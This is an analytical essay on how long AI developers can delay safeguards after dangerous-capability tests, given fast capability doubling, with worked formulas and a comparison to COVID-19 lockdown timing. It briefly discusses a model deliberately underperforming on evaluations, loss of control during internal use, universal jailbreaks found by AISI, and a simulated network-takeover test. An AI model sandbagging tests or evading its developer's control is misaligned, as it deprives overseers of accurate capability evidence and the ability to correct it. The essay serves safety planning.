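# How long safeguards can lag behind tests when dangerous AI capabilities double every few months

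## Lags, doubling times and thresholds

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. When a company finds such an ability, it needs protections against misuse, which often take months to build. Meanwhile, newer models keep getting better at the same tasks. Whether protections can safely lag behind tests therefore depends on how long the delay lasts and how fast the capability grows during it.

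Governments face a version of the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly, so officials may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

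### Testing for a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's survey of practice, describes methods that vary in speed. The quickest compare a new model with older ones on question sets that software can mark. Slower ones test a single skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. The slowest simulate a long stretch of an attack from start to finish and give the most direct evidence.

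The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The Institute, a government body, gives a model access to the mock network, and the model has to chain together 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The Institute estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. But the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize actions that would set off alarms. The Institute therefore concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

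The corresponding test for biological weapons requires people working in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, and the difference was not significant. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps, however. A pooled analysis put its success on a typical task at about 1.4 times that of the internet group,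 with a credible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because that range includes both a reduction in success and well over a doubling, the trial is less reassuring than the two completion rates suggest.

The result is also about models from mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, cites later work in which frontier models accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The two findings do not contradict each other, because accurate guidance is a different measure from a novice's success in the lab. But the older finding cannot establish what current models make possible.

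### Thresholds and safeguards

A capability threshold is the level of a capability at which a model would pose severe risk unless its developer adds new protections. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that twelve companies had published safety policies as of December 2025 and that nine of them set such thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry covered models that could meaningfully help a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, create a known threat. Anthropic's equivalent covered models that could significantly help people with that sort of background make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and deploy it. Google DeepMind's covered models that could help actors with low to medium resources in ways that add expected harm "at severe scale".

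These thresholds are not numerical, so somebody has to judge whether a score on a question set, or a 1.4-fold improvement with a wide error range, amounts to "meaningful" help. Calculating delays requires numbers, and it helps to distinguish two thresholds. The danger level is the measured capability at which a model without safeguards would pose an unacceptable risk. A trigger is a measured level, set in advance, at which a stated action must begin. A developer can place the trigger well below the danger level. The ratio of the danger level to the trigger is the margin, which determines the longest tolerable lag.

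A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a capability. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run separate monitoring programs (classifiers) that block dangerous outputs, ban abusive users, restrict access to people they have vetted, and protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. None of these measures is foolproof. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that, in testing up to late 2025, the Institute found a universal jailbreak, an attack that defeats safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it examined. Safeguards therefore work to varying degrees, and the date on which one starts to work depends on how much resistance to attack is required.

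### From capability to working safeguard

Seven stages lie between the moment a model first has a dangerous capability and the moment safeguards against it work. Stages 1 and 2 form the detection lag, which ends when a test result shows the capability. Stages 3 to 7 form the evaluation-to-mitigation lag. The total lag, L, is the sum of the two.

1. The capability goes untested until the next evaluation. Developers usually test at set points before, during and after a model's preparation for release, and an ability can appear between them.
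2. Evaluators run the test. By the Frontier Model Forum's account, automated comparisons take days, and closer tests of a model near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Trials with human participants are far slower. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that they can take months to plan and run.
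3. Analysts interpret the result. Tests can point in different directions: METR (2026), in an essay on the lessons of the 153-person trial, recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet AI access had no significant effect on whether novices finished the core laboratory work.
4. Someone with authority decides what to do. Many developers keep the people who test a model apart from the people who rule on its release, which protects the testers from commercial pressure and adds a handover.
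5. Engineers build the safeguard. METR estimates that recent classifiers against chemical and biological misuse took teams of software engineers months.
6. Testers attack the safeguard to see whether it holds, and engineers repair what the attacks expose.
7. The developer switches the safeguard on for everyone who can reach the model.

Stage 7 assumes that the developer still controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot add or enforce safeguards after release, because anyone can download the weights. For example, TechInformed reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and that Moonshot later released the weights.

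The time spent interpreting a test result could count toward either of the two lags. Counting it in the evaluation-to-mitigation lag puts the boundary between them at the date of the result, which outsiders can in principle look up. The date on which people agreed about what the result meant is much harder to find.

The start of the detection lag is even harder to date, because nobody observes it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test establishes only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since a model that fails a task may still be capable of it. In their best example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of common software flaws in one test. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. Getting a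 model to show its full ability, through tools, prompting, training or a larger computing budget, is called elicitation. Some elicitation takes no skill, as when the UK AI Security Institute let models process 100 million tokens (fragments of text) in its simulated attacks instead of 10 million, and their performance rose by as much as 59%. A model can thus fail to show a dangerous capability in a test while already having it, and the detection lag then continues until a better test exposes it.

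The stages of the evaluation-to-mitigation lag can overlap, and they can begin before the test result is known. METR recommends that companies develop safeguards before a test shows an urgent need for them, partly because early use lets engineers reduce false alarms, such as a model refusing an ordinary scientific question. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that further testing would put those models over a threshold. A company that does this may add protections it does not need, but it can reduce its evaluation-to-mitigation lag to nearly zero. It can also delay release until the safeguards are ready, so that outsiders cannot misuse the model during the lag unless they steal it, though the company's own use of the model may still carry risks.

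### Doubling time and the growth factor

The doubling time, D, is how long a measured quantity takes to double. The simulated network attack gives a rough example. The UK AI Security Institute found that, with a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for one from February 2026. This 5.8-fold rise is about two and a half doublings in 18 months, or roughly seven months per doubling. The exercise has only 32 steps, so the count cannot keep doubling for long, and the steps are not equally hard.

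Researchers mostly prefer to measure capability on a scale without a ceiling, such as a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, measured by how long a human expert would need. For cyber tasks at 50% success, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time in 2025 at roughly eight months at most.

A capability that doubles every D months goes through L/D doublings in L months, which multiplies it by 2^(L/D). The table gives this growth factor for doubling times of eight and four months.

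| Total lag (L) | Growth factor, D = 4 months | Growth factor, D = 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 8.0 | 2.8 |

Growth during a lag depends only on the ratio of L to D, so a six-month lag at the slower pace allows the same growth as a three-month lag at the faster one. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, which is why it rises from 2.8 to 8 in the bottom row. Because lags add, their growth factors multiply. With a doubling time of four months, a two-month detection lag lets the capability grow 1.4-fold and a four-month evaluation-to-mitigation lag lets it double, for 2.8-fold growth in all. Cutting a month from testing therefore reduces total growth by the same factor as cutting a month from engineering.

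The laboratory trial held its first session on 26 June 2025, and its results appeared nearly eight months later, on 18 February 2026. Nobody has shown that the relevant biological skills double on a regular schedule. If they doubled every eight months, the models available at publication would have been almost twice as capable as those available at the start. If they doubled every four months, the later models would have been almost four times as capable. METR counted four new frontier models launched during the trial alone.

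The formula describes the best models available at each date, not a single model, whose weights stay fixed even though better elicitation can get more out of it. It assumes a steady doubling time, so it will understate the change if growth speeds up during the lag. It also does not measure harm directly, and twice the time horizon does not mean twice the danger. A capability might double several times with little consequence and then, with one more doubling, pass the level at which an attack becomes feasible.

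A growth factor well above 1 does not prove that protection is falling behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a global catastrophe, compares the interval between important capability changes with the time needed to respond to them. A response time longer than that interval is a mismatch, but existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, and the developer may delay release. The gap widens when capability improves faster than control, but control can also improve quickly. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart and needed 10 minutes of expert work to break the safeguards of one and more than seven hours for the other, about 40 times the effort. That comparison covers only biological misuse, a heavily defended area, and the Institute found much less progress elsewhere.

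People usually compare this problem to an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections also grow exponentially, test results are some days out of date, and cases double while officials deliberate. Epidemics also provide evidence about the effects of delay, since researchers have estimated how many lives were lost to delays of a week or two. The comparison is limited because AI capabilities grow when companies keep building better models, whereas a virus spreads without anyone deciding that it should.

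## The longest tolerable lag in theory

Suppose a developer starts to respond when measured capability reaches the trigger, and needs working safeguards by the time capability reaches the danger level. Call the trigger K, the danger level H and the margin M, so that M = H/K. The lag of L months begins when the best models reach K, and by the end of it their capability has grown to K × 2^(L/D). The safeguards arrive in time if that is no higher than H. Dividing by K and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the longest tolerable lag:

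L ≤ D × log2(M)

The term log2(M) is the number of doublings between the trigger and the danger level. If models became dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and the developer set its trigger at 10 hours, the margin M would be 4, or two doublings. The longest tolerable lag would then be 16 months if the time horizon doubled every eight months, and eight months if it doubled every four.

Solving the same inequality for the trigger shows how early a developer with a known lag has to start:

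K ≤ H / 2^(L/D)

This form is often more practical, because a developer can move a trigger overnight, while shortening the lag means speeding up tests, decisions or engineering. Halving the trigger adds exactly one doubling time to the tolerable lag. With a low trigger, however, the developer has to start work on safeguards while models are still far from dangerous.

In practice, margins tend to be stated in words rather than numbers. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it cited its earlier finding that further incremental development of models like GPT-5-Thinking was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models operating beyond human control. That finding provided a margin because it covered models that did not exist yet. But "incremental" does not specify a number of doublings, so readers cannot calculate from it how long a lag would be safe.

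### A lag of eight and a half months

Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and takes two weeks to run the tests, a month to decide what to do and four months to build safeguards. The total lag is 8.5 months. These durations are illustrative, though two weeks is realistic for at least one kind of test. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 test runs behind a time-horizon estimate should take about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and reviewers have to check whether the model cheated.

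The table shows the result for three doubling times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated the two longer ones for hacking tasks, and the third, 3.45 months, represents a faster pace.

| Doubling time (D) | Doublings in 8.5 months | Growth factor | Highest safe trigger, as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.06 | 2.1 | 48% |
| 4.7 months | 1.81 | 3.5 | 29% |
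| 3.45 months | 2.46 | 5.5 | 18% |

The example assumes the worst case, in which capability reaches the trigger just after a test and goes undetected for the full three months until the next one. If tests are T months apart and a crossing is equally likely at any moment, the average wait is T/2. Using this average would reduce the total here to seven months, and the growth factor at the middle speed from 3.5 to 2.8. But a developer that plans for the average will be late about half the time, so a safety margin should cover the whole interval.

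Monthly tests would take two months off the worst case and reduce the growth factor at the middle speed to 2.6. Having safeguards ready in advance would take off four months and reduce the growth factor to 1.9. More frequent testing therefore helps here, but it cannot make up for slow engineering.

### Measurement error and hidden ability

So far the rule treats a test score as the truth. If a model's true capability could be E times the measured value, the developer has to subtract the error from its margin, also in doublings:

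L ≤ D × (log2(M) − log2(E))

METR (2026) estimates that its time-horizon measurements are usually off by about a factor of two in either direction, or one doubling. If capabilities double every 4.7 months, an underestimate of that size shortens the tolerable lag by 4.7 months, which is more time than the example allows for building the safeguards. To keep the 8.5-month lag, a developer would have to halve its triggers, to 24%, 14% and 9% of the danger level.

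The error is larger for stronger models. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval that reached 20 hours 25 minutes, about 2.1 doublings higher. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is almost 2.5 doublings above the estimate, which is as much as capability would grow in 8.5 months at the fastest speed in the table. METR had too few long tasks that these models still failed, and it warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) still described the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

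An error that inflates the trigger and the danger level by the same factor does not change the margin between them, because the margin is a ratio. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty about how long people take on each task included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings) in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Such an error cancels only if the developer measures the trigger and the danger level on the same scale. Nobody can safely find a danger level by crossing it, so a developer will probably have to rely on something like an expert's view that an attack takes 40 hours of skilled work, and an error in the benchmark would then change the margin.

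Some doublings may also be easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin within the 2-to-30-minute range could disappear much faster than the formula predicts. Outside that range, Fithian found that difficulty rises almost steadily with each doubling, so the formula is more reliable for horizons of several hours, where triggers for current models would probably lie.

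A test result is only a lower bound on ability, so incomplete elicitation always causes an underestimate. If full ability is G times what the test shows, the developer has to subtract another log2(G) doublings, but G is usually unknown. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the Institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, though it knows this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the Institute cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

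According to AISI, recent models also benefit disproportionately from a bigger token budget, which suggests that the gap between full and tested ability is growing. Tests would then underestimate how fast ability grows as well as its current level. If test results double every eight months and the ratio of full to tested ability doubles every 24 months, full ability doubles every six months. A developer that relies on its test results would therefore overestimate its tolerable lag by a third.

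How much hidden ability matters depends on the risk. Barnett and Thiergart point out that for misuse, only the abilities people can draw out of the model count, so evaluators need to be at least as good at drawing them out as attackers are. A model that acted against its developer's wishes might use abilities that no evaluator had found, and might deliberately do badly on tests, so no fixed allowance for G would reliably cover that case.

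### Jumps and acceleration

The formula assumes steady growth, but actual progress comes in steps as companies finish new models. In Cotra's figures, the best measured time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 between two releases two and a half months apart. That is 1.3 doublings, but the interval around the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the real step could have been tiny or far bigger. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored well above the trend lines, and the Institute could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

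Suppose that in the worked example the last test found a model just below the trigger, and the next model jumps by 1.3 doublings. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, steady growth between the two tests would have used only 0.6 doublings of the margin. Capability then grows by another 1.2 doublings in the remaining 5.5 months, so the total growth factor is about 5.5 instead of 3.5. Another jump during those months would raise it further.

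A jump larger than the margin takes a model from below the trigger to above the danger level in one step. No response that starts at the trigger is then fast enough, so the developer can only hold the model back. Barnett and Thiergart describe a related failure, in which the ability meant as a warning sign appears at the same time as the dangerous one. More frequent tests help if the gap between the two abilities is smaller than expected, but not if there is no gap.

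Companies know they are relying on this. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists "approximate continuity" among its background assumptions, meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. But the assumption relates capability to inputs, not to time. According to the same paper, AI systems that automate research could plausibly set off a feedback loop of accelerating growth. Capability could then rise smoothly with research effort and still use up a developer's margin in a few weeks.

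Acceleration changes the formula more than the other complications do. Suppose each doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time of the one before. A margin of n doublings then lasts

D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

where D is the length of the first doubling. With D at 4.7 months and r at 0.8, a margin of 8 (three doublings) gives 11.5 months instead of the 14.1 that steady growth would allow. Raising the margin to 16 adds only 2.4 months, where it would otherwise add 4.7. However large the margin gets, the total never reaches 23.5 months. Under steady growth a developer can always buy time with a lower trigger, but if growth keeps accelerating like this, there is a maximum lag that no trigger can extend.

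Whether growth will follow such a curve is unclear. METR compared several curves with its data from 2019 to March 2025 and found that steady exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a definite date. But METR sees a good argument for faster-than-exponential growth eventually, because an AI that could do any task a human can would have no upper limit on its time horizon. There is little data on how sharply growth would accelerate.

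Newer evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI doing research is probably most of the reason the faster pace has continued. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment also used a general index of capability, not time horizons. If time horizons sped up by the same amount, doubling the pace would halve both the doubling time and the tolerable lag at any given margin, and tripling it would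 cut both to a third.

An outdated estimate of the doubling time does similar damage. AISI's estimate for hacking tasks was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. In November, a developer might have set its trigger at 48% of the danger level, expecting 8.5 months between the two. At the February rate, it would have five.

### When tests miss the crossing

The worked example also takes for granted that the first test after a crossing will reveal it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled what happens if it might not. They place every danger on a single scale and give each part of the scale a detection rate r, which is high where evaluators have many good tests and low where they have few. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test reveals. If a model's true level is y_t, the probability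 that the estimate is no higher than some lower level y is

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y to y_t

If tests detect a crossing at a constant rate k, the chance that they have still missed it when the model is x units past the threshold is e^(−kx). This chance falls quickly as long as evaluators have tests for the levels above the threshold.

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and models become one unit more dangerous at each time step. With thorough testing, the expected detection lag is half a step. When they cut the detection rate to a quarter, the expected lag rises to 1.5 steps, and the chance of missing the crossing is a little under 10%. They then reduce the rate to almost nothing above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. This raises the chance of missing the crossing in the less thorough case to 40%, but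 it lowers the expected lag to 1.27 steps, because the average includes only crossings that are eventually detected and the slow detections have become misses. Any historical record of detection lags would have the same bias, because it cannot include crossings that nobody noticed.

If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested region, the chance of a miss rises to more than 80%. But putting all the tests at the threshold does not help, because evaluators would see no trend as models approached it and would have little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. They also warn that competition can push developers to stop investing in new tests. Early tests would keep the estimates accurate for a while, so the failure would be sudden and might come just after models had crossed the threshold.

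The model's time steps have no fixed length in months, and its numbers are illustrative. If one unit of danger were one doubling, lags of 0.5 and 1.5 steps would mean 1.4-fold and 2.8-fold growth before anyone knew, but the model doesn't establish that equivalence. It also assumes that there are no false alarms and that all dangers line up on one scale. The paper acknowledges that these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and that it is hard to infer detection rates from real evaluations. The model is good evidence that gaps in testing just above a threshold add substantially to the lag, but it doesn't show how many months they add.

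Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, used METR's data to make the simulation more realistic. It follows METR's trend, in which time horizons double about every seven months. It predicts frontier models' success rates on tasks of each length at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030. Bova also estimated from the data that doubling a task's length roughly doubles the cost of having a model attempt it.

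In the simulation, a full evaluation covers task lengths from those a model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. As models improve, this range moves to longer tasks, so the price of a full evaluation also doubles about every seven months. Evaluators who cannot afford it drop the hardest tasks first. Because the longest tasks are the most expensive, halving the budget removes slightly less than one doubling of task length from the top of the range, according to Bova's cost formula.

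Simulated models then attempted the remaining tasks, and Bova compared two ways of scoring the models. METR's method fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating a task's length to the chance of success, then finds the model's time horizon, which is the length at which that chance is 50%. The threshold was a time horizon of 2^20 seconds of human time, or about 12 days. The alternative, which Bova regards as business as usual, is a benchmark score that adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight. Its threshold was about 62.5, the score that a model with a 12-day time horizon would get on the full test.

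The weighted score worked well only when the budget was close to sufficient. With less money it detected the crossing late, and tighter budgets made it more likely to miss the crossing altogether by 2030. Dropping the hardest tasks removes the points they would have earned, so a model can cross the threshold while its score stays below 62.5. The logistic curve showed no such lag even under large budget cuts. It estimates the 50% point from successes and failures on the remaining tasks, even if none of them is that long.

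That is a strong argument against thresholds of the form "solves 60% of the benchmark", but the result makes the logistic method look better than it is. The simulated models followed exactly the kind of curve that Bova fitted to them, always with the same slope, while the slopes in METR's data vary considerably. The method also needs the model to fail some tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, so AISI could no longer say how far the model's ability exceeded the test. An evaluator that drops its hardest tasks will run into this problem sooner.

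Bova does not address how elicitation improves as researchers spend more time on a model, leaving that for future work. Both papers stop at detection, so they describe only one part of L and omit the time a company takes to act on what it learns.

### Delay or exposure

If the lag L is longer than the limit, capability stays above the danger level without working safeguards for L − D × log2(M) months, where D is the doubling time in months and M is the margin. With a lag of 8.5 months and a margin of 2, this period is half a month at a doubling time of 8 months, 3.8 months at 4.7 and about five months at 3.45.

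The consequences of a 3.8-month lag depend on who can use the model during that time. If the developer withholds it until the safeguards work, the public gets it 3.8 months later, the company loses some revenue, and outsiders have almost no opportunity to misuse it. If people are already using it, they could misuse it throughout those 3.8 months.

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or store a model that had passed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and carrying out a follow-up assessment. If it could not do so immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Storage matters because a model's weights can be stolen even if the model is never released. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined state actors could steal the weights of frontier models.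 Filters that the developer finishes after a theft will not apply to the stolen copy. Security against theft therefore has to work from the moment the weights exist, and delaying the release does not give the developer more time to build it.

Use inside the company is harder to classify. Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold, so a model can be in heavy use before its public release. Barnett and Thiergart write that a powerful model whose goals conflict with its developer's could cause a loss of control during training or internal use. Delaying release doesn't reduce that risk, so the whole lag counts as exposure to it.

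A model that passed every test before release may still cross the trigger later. An early version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts when AISI tested it, and a newer version completed it in six of ten. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. A developer that relies on waiting would have to test each such update before releasing it and leave some margin for users who find better ways to elicit the model's abilities.

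## What delay cost in pandemics

Pandemics give the clearest record of the harm from a late response, because governments count deaths. Some researchers simulate an epidemic with an earlier response, while others compare places that acted at different times. The simulations produce larger and more precise estimates, partly because researchers assume people would have responded to earlier measures just as they did to later ones.

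### Rerunning the spring of 2020

Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* reviews an early American simulation by Pei, Kandula and Shaman. Their model tracked infections in 3,142 counties linked by commuting and other travel. They used reported cases and deaths to estimate how fast the virus was spreading between 15 March and 3 May 2020, as Americans began to keep their distance. They then reran the simulation with the same sequence of transmission rates starting a week earlier. In their preprint, the earlier start led to 54% fewer reported deaths by 3 May (95% interval 44% to 64%), a reduction of about 35,000. Starting two weeks earlier reduced deaths by 89%. In the New York area, starting one week earlier reduced them by 86%.

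This design moves everything at once, including orders, advice and what people did out of fear. The Johns Hopkins reviewers thought this limited the study's usefulness, and that its results applied mainly to densely populated areas.

Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) at Imperial College London built a more detailed model of England in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. It separates people by age, represents care homes and hospital wards, and simulates a separate epidemic in each of seven health-service regions. The team fitted it to deaths, test results, hospital admissions, bed occupancy and antibody surveys, then changed the date of the first national lockdown, which the government announced on 23 March 2020. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced deaths up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900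 to 38,400). Locking down a week later raised them to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700).

In a December 2020 version of the work, *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, Knock, Whittles and Lees (2020) estimated a reduction from 36,700 to 15,700, or 57%, compared with 47% in the published paper.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) models only the growth of confirmed cases in England, to avoid assumptions about how long people stay infectious or how many others they infect. Cases grew by about 21% a day until 20–23 March, then by about 6% a day until 3–7 April, and then shrank by about 4% a day. Allowing for the delay between infection and testing, the researchers attributed the two changes to the voluntary distancing that began on 17 March and the mandatory lockdown that took effect on 24 March. In their model, starting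 both measures a week earlier reduced deaths up to 1 June from about 46,400 to 12,000. They also cite a model by Dagpunar with a similar result, 72% fewer deaths.

The last column of the table gives, for each result, the doubling time at which one week of growth would produce that difference in deaths.

| Simulation, response one week earlier | Deaths counted up to | Reduction in deaths | Ratio of actual to simulated deaths | Implied doubling time |
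|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues, United States | 3 May 2020 | 54% | 2.2 | 6.2 days |
| Pei and colleagues, New York area | 3 May 2020 | 86% | 6.9 | 2.5 days |
| Knock and colleagues, England | 1 July 2020 | 47% | 1.9 | 7.6 days |
| Arnold and colleagues, England | 1 June 2020 | 74% | 3.9 | 3.6 days |
| Dagpunar, UK | End of first wave | 72% | 3.6 | 3.8 days |

Simulations of other countries also come close to pure exponential growth. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of such models, cites one for China in which acting five days later led to 351,874 cases and acting five days earlier led to 40,991. These figures imply 8.6-fold growth in ten days, or a doubling every 3.2 days. The review also cites a German model in which a five-day shift changed cumulative cases at least threefold. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*,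 which describes the German model, reports that introducing restrictions suddenly or gradually made little difference as long as the change was centred on the same day.

### The Inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths

The Imperial estimate became politically important in November 2025, when the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, published its findings on government decisions. *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* (Ireland, 2025) reports the inquiry's conclusion that a mandatory lockdown on 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48%. The inquiry also found that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

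The Office for Statistics Regulation objected to two things in the executive summary. The summary stated that modelling "has established" that deaths "would have been reduced", which overstated the certainty of the result. It also credited the whole reduction in deaths to the earlier lockdown. The regulator's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* explains that Neil Ferguson of Imperial College, one of the modellers, confirmed that the simulation had brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March.

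The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied on 19 February 2026 in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He accepted that the word "established" was "too definitive" and pointed out that the main report had used "estimated" and "could have". He kept the conclusion that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, saying it rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard. On the second objection, he wrote that the academic paper had not made clear that it accounted for voluntary restrictions, and that Ferguson's clarification did "not change the position". But the clarification does change what the 23,000 refers to. A government that had already given its advice on 16 March, and was deciding only whether to make it compulsory that day, could not have expected to save that many lives.

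Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, went further than the regulator. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports three of their arguments. The first, that the model depends on untestable assumptions, is partly right. Hospital data constrain how fast the virus was spreading in March 2020, but no data can show how the public would have reacted to the same announcements a week earlier. Ferguson's clarification supports the second argument, that the model mixes the effect of legal restrictions with that of voluntary changes in behaviour. The third, that the model was a scenario exercise and not a peer-reviewed, replicated study, is wrong about the main source, because Knock and colleagues published their model in a scientific journal in July 2021, and it looked back at the first wave instead of projecting it.

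That uncertainty affects every simulation in the table. The UK had reported only 319 cases by 9 March. A week later it had reported 1,543, and people had watched hospitals in northern Italy fill up. If fear made the measures work, the same measures might have worked less well a week earlier, when people had seen less bad news. Pei and colleagues also acknowledged that the public may be slower to comply when it is less aware of the risk.

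### Why the saving was smaller than exponential growth predicts

If infections double every three to four days, they multiply by between 3.4 and 5 in a week. If deaths were exactly proportional to infections, acting a week earlier would have reduced deaths by 70% to 80%. In the Imperial model, deaths fell by 47%, a factor of 1.9.

The most natural explanation is that growth had slowed before the lockdown. Arnold and colleagues found that cases grew 21% a day early on, which multiplies them by 3.8 in a week, and 6% a day after voluntary distancing began, which multiplies them by only 1.5. At their growth rates, moving only the lockdown earlier, with the voluntary measures left where they were, reduces total cases by a factor of roughly 1.7, which is close to the Imperial figure. Moving both earlier reduces total cases by a factor of almost four.

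However, this explanation doesn't work if the Imperial team also moved both, as Ferguson told the regulator. He gave a different reason in an earlier witness statement (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). He described the 48% as a reduction in deaths up to the end of November 2020, and wrote that it was not larger because lower infections in spring made the autumn wave grow slightly faster. This doesn't explain the published result either, because the paper counts deaths only up to 1 July, before the autumn wave.

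Care homes may account for some of the difference. They had about 28% of England's COVID-19 deaths by 1 August 2020, and in the Imperial model infections inside them kept rising after the lockdown had reduced transmission elsewhere. Halving contact between residents and the general population barely changed care home deaths in the model, because the virus was hard to stop once it was inside. Deaths there may therefore not have fallen in proportion to infections outside. Part of the gap remains unexplained, because the paper does not divide it between these causes and describes the earlier scenario only as starting the lockdown a week sooner.

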